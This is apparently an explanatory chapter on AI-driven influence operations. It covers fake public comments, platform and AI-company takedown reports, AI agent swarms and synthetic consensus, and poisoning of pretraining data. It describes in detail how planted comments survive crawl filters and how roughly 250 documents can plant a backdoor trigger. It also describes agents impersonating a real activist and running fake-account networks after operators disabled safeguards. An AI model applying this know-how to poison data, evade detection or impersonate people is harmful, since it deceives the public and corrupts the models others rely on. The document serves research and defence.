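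Agents can shape a group's language without being told to persuade anyone. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people and agents were paired at random for 40 rounds, described the same abstract shape, and saw each other's descriptions. When agents made up an eighth of the group, the final descriptions were 8 percent more alike than in an all-human group, and the agents mostly adapted to the humans. When agents made up a third, the descriptions were 23 percent less alike. At three-quarters, agreement recovered, but people had adopted the agents' way of describing the shape, listing triangles and squares where they might otherwise have written about a sitting rabbit.

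When groups worked out shared descriptions of shapes, agents supplied 60.7 percent of the words in the final vocabulary even when they made up a third of the group. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents' common training, which made their initial descriptions similar, and to their tendency not to change them. An operator who runs many accounts on one model therefore gets some of this coordination without arranging it. The percentage doesn't apply to political arguments, though, because describing a shape is a much lower-stakes task. A smaller model had less influence in the same task, which gives some reason to expect today's models to have more influence than the one tested.

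AI can also shift a discussion without posting anything of its own. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or polish posts on contested subjects while preserving the writer's meaning. The edits still leaned in consistent directions, such as toward gun control and against atheism. The researchers then modeled a network in which each person repeatedly averages their original opinion with the AI-edited opinions they read from others.

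In a simplified case, everyone starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the AI moves each expressed opinion a tenth of the way toward 0.8. One edit turns 0.5 into 0.53. If people give their original opinion a weight of 20 percent and what they read 80 percent, the group settles at about 0.59, nearly three times the shift from one edit. With the weights reversed, the group settles at about 0.507, a smaller shift than one edit makes. Whether the network amplifies or damps a small bias therefore depends on how strongly people hold to their original opinions, which is harder to measure than the bias.

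### Volume does not buy attention

The main objection to the arithmetic is that it leaves out readers. A comment can persuade only the people it reaches, and attention is even more concentrated than posting. Glenski and Weninger point out that Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments under a post by default, although popular posts often drew thousands. If 1,455 comments were planted in such a thread, almost nobody would see most of them.

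In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) found that a simple intervention on Reddit had little effect. They selected 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users and gave most of them a paid award, from either an account that looked human or a self-identified bot. The awards did not increase how much the recipients wrote over the next 12 hours or how much response their writing received. Recipients wrote less when a bot explained that they had won a lottery. The most common value for both activity and response was zero. The experiment tested awards rather than arguments, and Oda and colleagues caution that agents that can hold a conversation might have more effect.

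Reaching people with a political argument is difficult even through a chatbot they already use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For one group, the assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. After five weeks, only a third of this group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. By the end of the study, 40 percent had never seen it mentioned.

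The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The arguments persuaded people who engaged with them, but they seldom reached anyone. On a forum, unlike in a private assistant, several accounts can create an apparent majority, and readers can encounter the arguments without raising the subject themselves. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer persuasion from message volume.

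The objection applies fully only to signals that depend on readers. Suppose an analyst weights comments by views, and a planted comment gets a tenth as many views as a genuine one. Reaching 60 percent in the Reddit example then takes ten times as many comments, about 14,500. If the analyst only counts comments, the original 1,455 are enough, even if nobody reads them. A crawler also saves ignored comments along with popular ones, as long as both are on the page. An operation that has no effect on the public can therefore still change the data that officials, journalists or AI developers receive.

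### The net neutrality comments

In one real case, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million public comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality, a set of rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

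Fake comments came from both sides. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments for repeal, or roughly 50 cents per comment. A 19-year-old in California used automated software and invented identities to submit more than 7.7 million comments against repeal. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* identifies him only as a college student. Investigators never traced another 1.6 million comments against repeal, many of which gave addresses outside the United States.

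Subtracting the fakes leaves about 4.2 million comments. By the formula, if these had split evenly, 1.05 million one-sided additions would have produced a 60 percent majority. The student alone sent seven times that number. With millions of fakes on each side, the genuine comments could only have moved overall support for repeal between 39 percent, if all of them had opposed it, and 58 percent, if all of them had supported it.

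Any official who relied on the tally would have learned very little about the public, but it is less clear that any official relied on it. The FCC repealed the rules, but the campaign's internal documents describe its aim as giving the chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Such cover is useful to a chairman who has already made up his mind, and the counts don't show that the commission would have decided differently without it.

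The industry's fake comments were discovered through the names attached to them. Broadband for America's campaign had paid marketing companies to find real supporters. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) describes six firms that were supposed to attract supporters with prizes but made up the comments instead. One advertising company claimed 1.5 million people had agreed to take part, but investigators established that none had, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. The company had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from stolen records posted online in 2016, and most of the rest from its own list for an earlier FCC proceeding.

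The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, but criticized the campaign's organizers for ignoring warning signs. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay more than $4.4 million. The same kind of fraud extended beyond the FCC. Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* mentions more than 100 other campaigns, with another million fake comments and 3.5 million fake signatures.

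Soon after the findings appeared, Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had caught the scheme because it was crude, and that AI could generate genuine-seeming comments on the same scale. They are right that AI could write more convincing comments, but better writing would not have hidden that 1.4 million of the names came from a known data breach, or persuaded those people that they had agreed to comment. Investigators could check the names and addresses that the FCC's commenters gave. On a forum where people write under invented usernames, investigators have no such list and must look for links between the accounts.

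## What takedowns reveal about fake accounts and AI agents

In a takedown, a company removes a group of accounts at once after finding enough links between them to conclude that one party runs them all. Takedowns usually come with a public report, and these reports provide most of the public evidence on who runs fake accounts, how large the networks are, and what the operators use AI for.

### How investigators link accounts

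The clues that expose fake networks are often mundane, such as registration dates and shared hosting. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes about 70 news sites that looked like independent local newsrooms in different countries. Their domains were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and all the sites ran on the same hosting setup under one operator's account. More than 250 X accounts, most of them created in June and July 2025, commented on the articles. On September 11 that year, sites in the network published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency.

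A shared creation date proves little, because huge numbers of people open accounts in any month. Several weak clues together are better evidence, but not as good as they seem. If unrelated accounts match on each of three independent clues one time in twenty, a pair matches on all three once in 8,000 times. But 1,000 accounts form 499,500 pairs, so about 62 pairs of strangers would still match on all three. A shared hosting account is much stronger evidence, because strangers almost never have one in common.

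AI companies can also see an operation while its operators are still preparing it. Iranian users who had hidden their location from Anthropic named their institutions and job titles in conversations with Claude. However, Anthropic can't see what happens to the material after the operators publish it, and has to rely on public research and other companies to find out.

Each company can act only on its own service. When Anthropic bans an operator, the operator loses a writing tool but keeps the websites and X accounts, so companies share identifying details with one another. Anthropic found a network in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI, and another in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries.

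Academic investigators can expose a network but not remove it. In *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025), Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reviewed several explanations for one operation and concluded that an unidentified Israeli government agency, or a closely supervised subcontractor, fitted the evidence best. Attributions are often this uncertain because technical evidence makes it easier to identify the people running the accounts than whoever is paying them.

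Meta, then called Facebook, did much to establish the public takedown report after the 2016 American election. In September 2017 it disclosed about 470 accounts and pages, probably run from Russia, that had bought about 3,000 ads. It later announced removals of coordinated inauthentic behavior case by case, then in monthly and quarterly reports that typically listed the number of accounts, their followers and their ad spending. Meta also acts on other companies' findings and comments on individual cases. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* reports that in 2024 Meta banned Stoic, an Israeli firm that also appeared in OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations.

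That first report, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), found that OpenAI's services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. OpenAI has exposed 30 such operations in two and a half years.

### Networks for which AI wrote the material

In August 2026, X announced that it had found "a bot farm of approximately 200,000 accounts", and that 200 of them were posting in ways that could manipulate the American debate about AI and energy. Some of these posts blamed data centers for household electricity prices. This was the largest removal of 2026, but it came with the fewest details. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X gave no figures for reach and did not explain what the other 99.9 percent of the accounts were doing.

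The smaller number is the relevant one for public opinion. If each of the 200 accounts wrote 17 comments, the average in the Reddit experiment, they could move an evenly divided discussion of 13,600 comments to 60 percent on one side. But finding these accounts does not mean that opposition to data centers is fake. TechRadar points out that genuine data support many of the concerns about electricity demand and bills. After the takedown, it would be a mistake for an analyst either to count every post raising these concerns or to dismiss them all.

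Two months earlier, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) had described similar activity by two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of the first group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips about rising electricity costs and posted them on X beside links to genuine news stories. They posed as Americans and probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients.

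Users in the second, "Tech and Tariffs", asked for large numbers of short comments criticizing American trade and technology policy. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI linked them to other X accounts that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been stolen. Accounts from both sets had quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them independently.

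The French advertising agency worked on a larger scale, using Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, an average of 127 for each fake news site. Besides the 250 commenting accounts, it ran about 70 X accounts in the sites' names. Its politics varied, and it sometimes rewrote one story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anyone comparing the sites would have thought that separate newsrooms disagreed. Of the articles, 318 were about the Democratic Republic of Congo and mostly favored its government. Anthropic suspected a paying client with a stake in the conflict there, but could not confirm who it was and found no evidence that a government was in charge.

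Anthropic also banned an account that it linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The company sold a platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia, with about 1,000 fake X accounts. It used Claude to build the software, which combined census and voter data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Customers could set how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. This case suggests that view counts, which can make silent readers visible, can also be bought. The platform's dashboard showed figures in the millions for one official's account. Anthropic could not verify them, and a company that sells influence has an incentive to report large numbers.

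Some operators work harder to look authoritative than to look numerous. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes ChatGPT users who promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. One text called Germany's former governing "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and a German or English writer would be unlikely to use it.

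ChatGPT wrote the institute's promotional posts but not the articles on its site. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings but did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners. The institute's website stayed online.

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian operation that combined planted articles with mass commenting. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and their pitches to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared on about a dozen sites. i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) reported that Middle East Monitor, which has almost two million Facebook followers, published at least 21 of them under four of the invented names.

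The same people generated batches of comments in English and Persian. Some promoted the planted articles. Dozens of batches were hostile replies to posts by Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster critical of the Iranian government. OpenAI found relatively few likes, views or replies, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

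### The Breakout Scale

Investigators compare such different operations using the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an influence operation spread beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo, who later became an investigator at OpenAI, proposed the scale in a 2020 Brookings Institution paper. The table gives the ratings OpenAI and Anthropic published between June and October 2026.

| Category | How far the operation spread | Operations rated in 2026 |
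|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs"; Kenyan tweets |
| Two | Several platforms without breakout, or one platform with breakout into several communities | French agency; Turkish company; Iranian comments; Iranian opposition network |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakout into several communities | Burke Institute (lower end); Bangladeshi videos; Iranian state institutions; network linked to the United Arab Emirates |
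| Four | Pickup by media outside the social platforms | Iranian articles; Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Amplification by politicians or celebrities | Russian operation in Latin America |
| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | None |

The Russian operation in Latin America was the first that OpenAI had placed in Category Five. Its operators reported that they had posed as an education authority and emailed schools in Lima, asking them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera as a nationalist leader, but many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says a Polish article about the event then led a far-right member of the European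 Parliament to propose an entry ban on people who support Bandera.

The operation that received the year's highest rating relied on old-fashioned impersonation and did not require a crowd of fake accounts. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and those reports exposed the operation. OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

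Across its 30 cases, OpenAI found that operations that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026)). This is partly a result of the rating scale, on which pickup by a news outlet qualifies an operation for Category Four. The Iranian case is better evidence because the same operators tried both methods. Their articles reached established publications with substantial audiences, while their comments drew little response. However, a publication's follower count doesn't show how many people read a particular article.

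The ratings also depend on judgment. Anthropic put the Turkish company's network in Category Two because it used several platforms but showed no sign of reaching real communities. It put a set of fake news videos from Bangladesh in Category Three, although it found no evidence that they had reached an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. By the standard it applied to the Turkish company, the videos belong in Category Two.

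A bigger difficulty is that the scale measures spread among people, while a campaign can distort online signals of public opinion without spreading. The Kenyan operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets, many of which praised the energy minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices. Anthropic rated the campaign Category One and concluded that it had failed to reach real people. But if a hashtag has 500 genuine posts split evenly between two sides, adding 125 posts to one side raises its share to 60 percent. The operator could have produced those 125 posts in three batches.

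### Networks that agents ran

The Kenyan operator received the tweets ready to copy and paste, so a person still had to arrange the posting. One person in rural Bangladesh automated more of the work. A script sent requests to Claude and collected 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. This person turned the output into videos, and a second script scheduled them on YouTube well in advance. The system produced at least 300 false stories with little supervision. But it repeated a fixed sequence of steps and did not adapt to viewers' responses, so it was not an AI agent in the full sense.

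Anthropic found something closer to an agent in a network it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Several people shared an agent with long-term memory files, which let it keep producing material without a person directing each session. One user had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it that it was now that man, and used it to hold political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realize AI was involved. The organization still had a committee approve content and managers review it.

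In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported on campaigns in which agents ran the accounts as well (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). Operators in Iran, China and Israel reportedly built the agents from Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of these agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages. American officials described this as one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts.

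The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, posted memes and criticism of Republicans, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. They were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers, according to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), ChinaTechNews's summary of the *Times* investigation. Officials said less about the Chinese campaign, only that it had experimented with the same approach.

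One of the two Israeli campaigns came from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. It used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to control thousands of accounts that interacted with posts about Israel's coming national elections. Maor Sellek, one of the founders, called this a safety experiment to learn how people might abuse poorly protected models, and admitted the company should have told the platforms. Meta said it had detected and removed most of the accounts. Whatever IntelEye intended, anyone counting reactions to those posts would have counted its accounts along with real voters.

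This is the best public evidence so far that agents have run whole networks outside a laboratory, but it is thin, because much of it comes from anonymous officials and outsiders cannot examine the accounts as they could the French agency's websites. Frenkel and her colleagues also call the campaigns crude.

The follower figure is also hard to interpret, because some people may have followed several of the accounts and some of the followers may have been fake. For comparison, Telegram channels in the Burke Institute case generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each, and one operator had ChatGPT make logos for a dozen of them. On these rough numbers, the agent-run accounts had no larger a following than channels that people ran with a little help from ChatGPT. Agents seem to have reduced the labor of running a network, but that does not by itself attract an audience.

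### AI swarms and synthetic consensus

In a January 2026 *Science* article on malicious AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues say they think this labor was the main obstacle. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a common goal while varying what they say. The agents adjust to the reactions they get, work across platforms, and need little human oversight. A swarm can also divide an argument among characters who seem unconnected.

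The paper calls the result synthetic consensus, the false impression that many independent people agree. In the debate about the bus lane, one agent might write as a shopkeeper worried about deliveries, another as the parent of a disabled child, and a third as a cyclist who dislikes the junction design. Over several weeks, the swarm could repeat the arguments that win sympathy and abandon the rest. It would look to readers as if people with different lives and reasons had reached the same conclusion.

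Readers have good reason to be convinced when many accounts seem to agree independently. If eleven people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. If one person runs all eleven accounts, the majority is right at most 60 percent of the time, and less if that person is lying. Synthetic consensus exploits the sensible habit of giving more weight to independent agreement, so telling people to think harder about each comment would do little to counter it.

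The campaigns in the *Times* investigation match parts of the definition. Agents opened accounts, coordinated their messages and worked on several platforms with little supervision. The published descriptions contain much less evidence that the agents adjusted to readers' reactions or built lasting personas that could win a community's trust.

Skeptics reply that producing material was never the hardest part. When OpenAI published its first report in 2024, Nimmo argued that AI gave operators more text and better translations but did not solve the problem of distributing it credibly. Two years later, Anthropic found that most of the content in its cases had drawn little or no real engagement. The widest genuine reach came from radio and television channels that already had audiences. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, Renée DiResta (2026), who studies online influence campaigns, accepts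 that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but regards their effect on public opinion as an open question.

These operations may look weak partly because the companies caught them early, but that probably doesn't fully explain the French network's failure. Anthropic describes that network as disrupted before it could build a real audience, but it had already published almost 9,000 articles over at least several months.

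The two sides disagree most about whether agents can get their posts in front of readers. A swarm does not need followers of its own if it can join conversations that already have readers. The Iranian commenters tried something like this by replying to Iran International's posts, but they got little response. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because people had ordered those replies in bulk and many were simply hostile. An agent that spent months as a helpful member of a local forum would be a better test, but investigators have not yet published such a case. The skeptics are right about the operations exposed so far, but Schroeder and colleagues describe a capability that those operations mostly lacked.

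The skeptics' argument is about human readers, but counts and web crawls also include material that few people see, such as content from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites.

### What takedown figures leave out

Investigators can report only the networks they find. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Applied to takedowns, if one company finds *n*₁ networks, another finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

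*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose one company finds 20 networks and the other finds 15, with five in common. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5, or 60. Together the companies have found 30, so an estimated 30 remain undiscovered.

The method works only if the two searches are independent, and takedowns violate that condition. Companies exchange tips, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Kenya, which helps them catch operators but distorts the estimate of how many are still at large. If tips raised the overlap from five networks to ten, the estimated total would fall to 30 and nearly all the hidden networks would seem to disappear. A network skilled enough to evade detection by one company will also tend to evade the other, which also makes the estimate too low.

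Removals are also a poor guide to whether fake accounts are becoming more common, because they depend on both how many fake accounts exist and what share the platform detects. If removals double, there may be twice as many fake accounts, or the platform may have become twice as good at finding them. X's figure of 200,000 is consistent with either explanation. A large number could also come from a single search for ordinary spam that has little to do with politics.

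The reports also do not measure changes of opinion. Likes and replies show that somebody reacted, but a person can be persuaded by a comment without clicking on anything, or reply because the comment was ridiculous. To measure persuasion, researchers would need to compare people who saw the material with similar people who did not. The platforms have records of who saw what, but none of the 2026 reports includes such a comparison. Low engagement makes a large effect on readers unlikely, but it does not prove there was no effect.

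Companies also decide which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate what share of influence operations use agents. Many cases are also hard to classify. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be part of an operation or innocent. A company that bans users on weaker evidence will report more operations and ban more innocent people.

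Commercial interest can influence which cases a company publicizes. The campaigns in OpenAI's June report criticized data centers, which OpenAI needs, and spread false claims about the security of ChatGPT. OpenAI disclosed that the campaigns had weak results and acknowledged that the debate over data centers was legitimate. Still, it had more reason to publicize those campaigns than a campaign in favor of building data centers, and outsiders cannot see the cases it left out.

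AI companies can observe only people who use their own services. A company that offers a model over the internet can read an operator's requests, refuse some of them and close the account. Claude, for example, refused some of the Turkish company's requests. When operators download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer can't see their requests or cut off their access. The agent-run campaigns of 2026 relied on downloaded models, and OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasizes them. If more operators switch to these models, OpenAI and Anthropic could report fewer influence operations while the number of agent-run accounts rises, and the platforms where those accounts post would be mainly responsible for finding them.

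## Planted text in the data that models are trained on

When a platform deletes a fake account, copies of its posts that a crawler has already saved remain, and a developer can train a model on them years later. Researchers use the term data poisoning for planting material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. To work during pretraining, planted text has to get into the dataset and then affect the model's behavior despite the trillions of other words there.

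### From a web page to a training dataset

Many open datasets start from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that a nonprofit updates about once a month. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) traced comments from this archive through the filters for Dolma 3, the training data of an open model called Olmo. They replaced existing comments on saved pages with their own short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and posted nothing on live sites.

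Comments can be planted only on pages that accept them, and the researchers found a comment system on few of the 181,857 pages they scanned. An extraction program then reduces each page to plain text, discarding menus and other clutter. Rules then reject pages that are too short, too repetitive or on a blocklist, a filter keeps only English, and a classifier scores the quality of the writing.

| Step | Share that passes | Left from a million pages |
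|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

About 0.13 percent of pages therefore end up in the dataset with a planted comment. Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's 0.067 percent share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison overstates the amount of planted text, because a planted comment is a few dozen words at the bottom of somebody else's page.

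Most of the loss comes from pages without comments, which an operator would skip. On pages with comments, about 4 percent of planted comments reached the dataset. At that rate, placing 250 comments takes about 6,300 attempts, compared with roughly 190,000 if the operator tries pages at random. Both figures are small compared with the 7.7 million comments that one student sent to the FCC. Both hold only if the sites' spam protection lets the comments through, which the researchers could not test without posting on real sites.

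The filters keep or discard whole pages, without separating the article from the comments or one commenter from another, so they have no specific check for very active users. If one reader wrote nine of the ten comments under the bus-lane article, the dataset would include either all ten or none. WordPress, the blogging software, accounted for 85.2 percent of the pages with comments, so the heavy users whose comments reach an open dataset this way are mostly regulars on blogs and small sites, not the people who dominate X or Naver.

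Mass-produced text can get past filters that remove duplicates. When Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicate documents, it made no difference to the planted comments. Such a filter compares whole pages, so it misses the same comment posted under two different articles. Duplicates can also survive when they are collected at different times. The makers of FineWeb, a large open dataset, remove duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that stays online for years can enter again with every new crawl. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million articles by state-run or state-funded media from FineWeb. Removing duplicates across all crawls would have left 58 million.

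Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims, written in ordinary English, that favored one company over another.

A source's share of the training data can also grow because other sources leave. Li and colleagues found that outlets under government editorial control supplied 39 percent of the state-media pages in English crawls in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. The last and steepest part of that rise happened because independent public broadcasters blocked crawlers while the controlled outlets mostly stayed. These figures use 2025 judgments of who controls each outlet for every year; with 2022 judgments, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent. The effect in English is still small, because state media of all kinds made up only 0.19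 percent of English pages in 2025, compared with 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages.

### Choosing and mixing the sources

Developers also decide how much weight to give each source. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that developers often give Wikipedia extra weight. Wikipedia supplied 4.3 percent of the data for the first OLMo models. Zhang and colleagues combine this figure with an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia just before developers copy it. On these figures, one attacker could alter a little under 0.3 percent of the whole dataset.

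OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose training data for GPT-2, released in 2019. It collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three, which was meant to show that someone had found the page worth reading. A Reddit post starts with one point from its author, so in principle upvotes from two cooperating accounts could bring it to the threshold.

Open datasets such as Dolma 3 and FineWeb rely on broad crawls and automatic filters. Developers also get forum text through contracts. In 2024, Google and OpenAI each signed an agreement with Reddit for access to its posts and comments. Reddit's data interface can supply the author and score of each comment. A developer with those records could limit how much any one account contributes, which is far harder to do with an archive of crawled pages. But a limit per account does little against Sybil accounts, because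 one operator can spread text across many of them.

### How much of the web AI writes

In training data, planted text is now mixed with a great deal of ordinary text that AI also wrote. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and estimated that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

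Detectors of AI writing make mistakes, so the researchers estimated the error rates and corrected for them. Pages saved before 2022 helped with this, because almost anything flagged in them had to be a false alarm. The estimate still includes pages that a person wrote and a model only polished.

It also covers all the pages in a crawl. The share must be higher among new pages, since many pages in the crawl date from before language models were in common use. Visokay and colleagues mention two studies of new material whose findings differ on the recent trend. One found a substantial increase among newly archived English pages up to the middle of 2025. The other, by the company Graphite, found that AI's share of new English articles had leveled off from early 2025 to early 2026.

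Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many important sites link to them. The two lowest groups, which consist of the sites of small businesses, local organizations and individuals, accounted for nearly four-fifths of the increase in AI text. In the lowest group, 27.5 percent of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6 percent in the highest.

Hardly any of this text is meant to manipulate anyone, so a developer who tries to remove planted text by discarding everything a detector flags as AI-written will also lose the websites of many ordinary businesses, such as roofing contractors and pizza restaurants. AI authorship also doesn't show whether many people hold an opinion or only one.

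### Hidden responses to a rare trigger

The best-known poisoning experiments plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger the model acts normally, so routine testing misses the backdoor. Earlier work assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, large models would be fairly safe, because poisoning even 0.1 percent of a trillion tokens would take a billion tokens.

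In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). The researchers trained 36 of them on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the other 36 on either half or twice that amount. They seeded each training set with 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. They then gave the models ordinary text with and without the trigger, and measured how incoherent the continuations became.

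The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the training data.

Souly and colleagues also resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The number of planted documents again mattered far more than their percentage. The same was true when they fine-tuned chat models, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

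A likely explanation is that only the planted documents teach the model what should follow the trigger, because the trigger appears nowhere else. In the formula for shifting a count, *V* is zero, so the planted documents make up 100 percent of the evidence, however few there are. The model only needs enough examples to learn the pattern.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is near-constant only within limits. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments in which models learned to answer "Michael" in German and other prompts normally. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the effect persisted at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples. With 500, adding clean data weakened it. For part of the range, clean data helped the attack, perhaps because a model that sees only poisoned examples never learns when *not* to switch to German.

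More complicated behavior seems to require more planted text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested hidden behavior in a model acting as an agent. When planted text made up 0.01 percent of the data or less, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 percent of prompts by the end of training. Each setting had only one run, so the exact rate is uncertain, but it is far lower than in the simpler experiments, where the trigger reliably produced gibberish.

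The experiment also doesn't show that 6,300 blog comments can plant a backdoor, even though the survival rate for comments implies that about 250 of them would reach the training data. The documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. A planted comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain only about 3 percent as much text as 250 documents. Souly and colleagues also put their documents straight into the training set, where no quality filter could reject the gibberish.

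After pretraining, developers train the raw text predictor again to turn it into a helpful assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of this training, though they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the effects of planted text last through assistant training, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them planted, and then put it through two rounds of assistant training. Three of the four effects lasted. Models still produced gibberish or repeated confidential instructions when given a trigger, and they still favored particular products and false facts without one. The fourth attack, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not last through ordinary safety training. The gibberish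 response, the simplest of the four, lasted even when planted text made up only 0.001 percent of the data.

### Changing an ordinary opinion

An operator who wants a model to describe the bus lane or a political party unfavorably can't rely on a secret phrase to trigger that response, because users will ask in their own words. The planted text also has to influence the model's answers despite everything else in the dataset on that subject.

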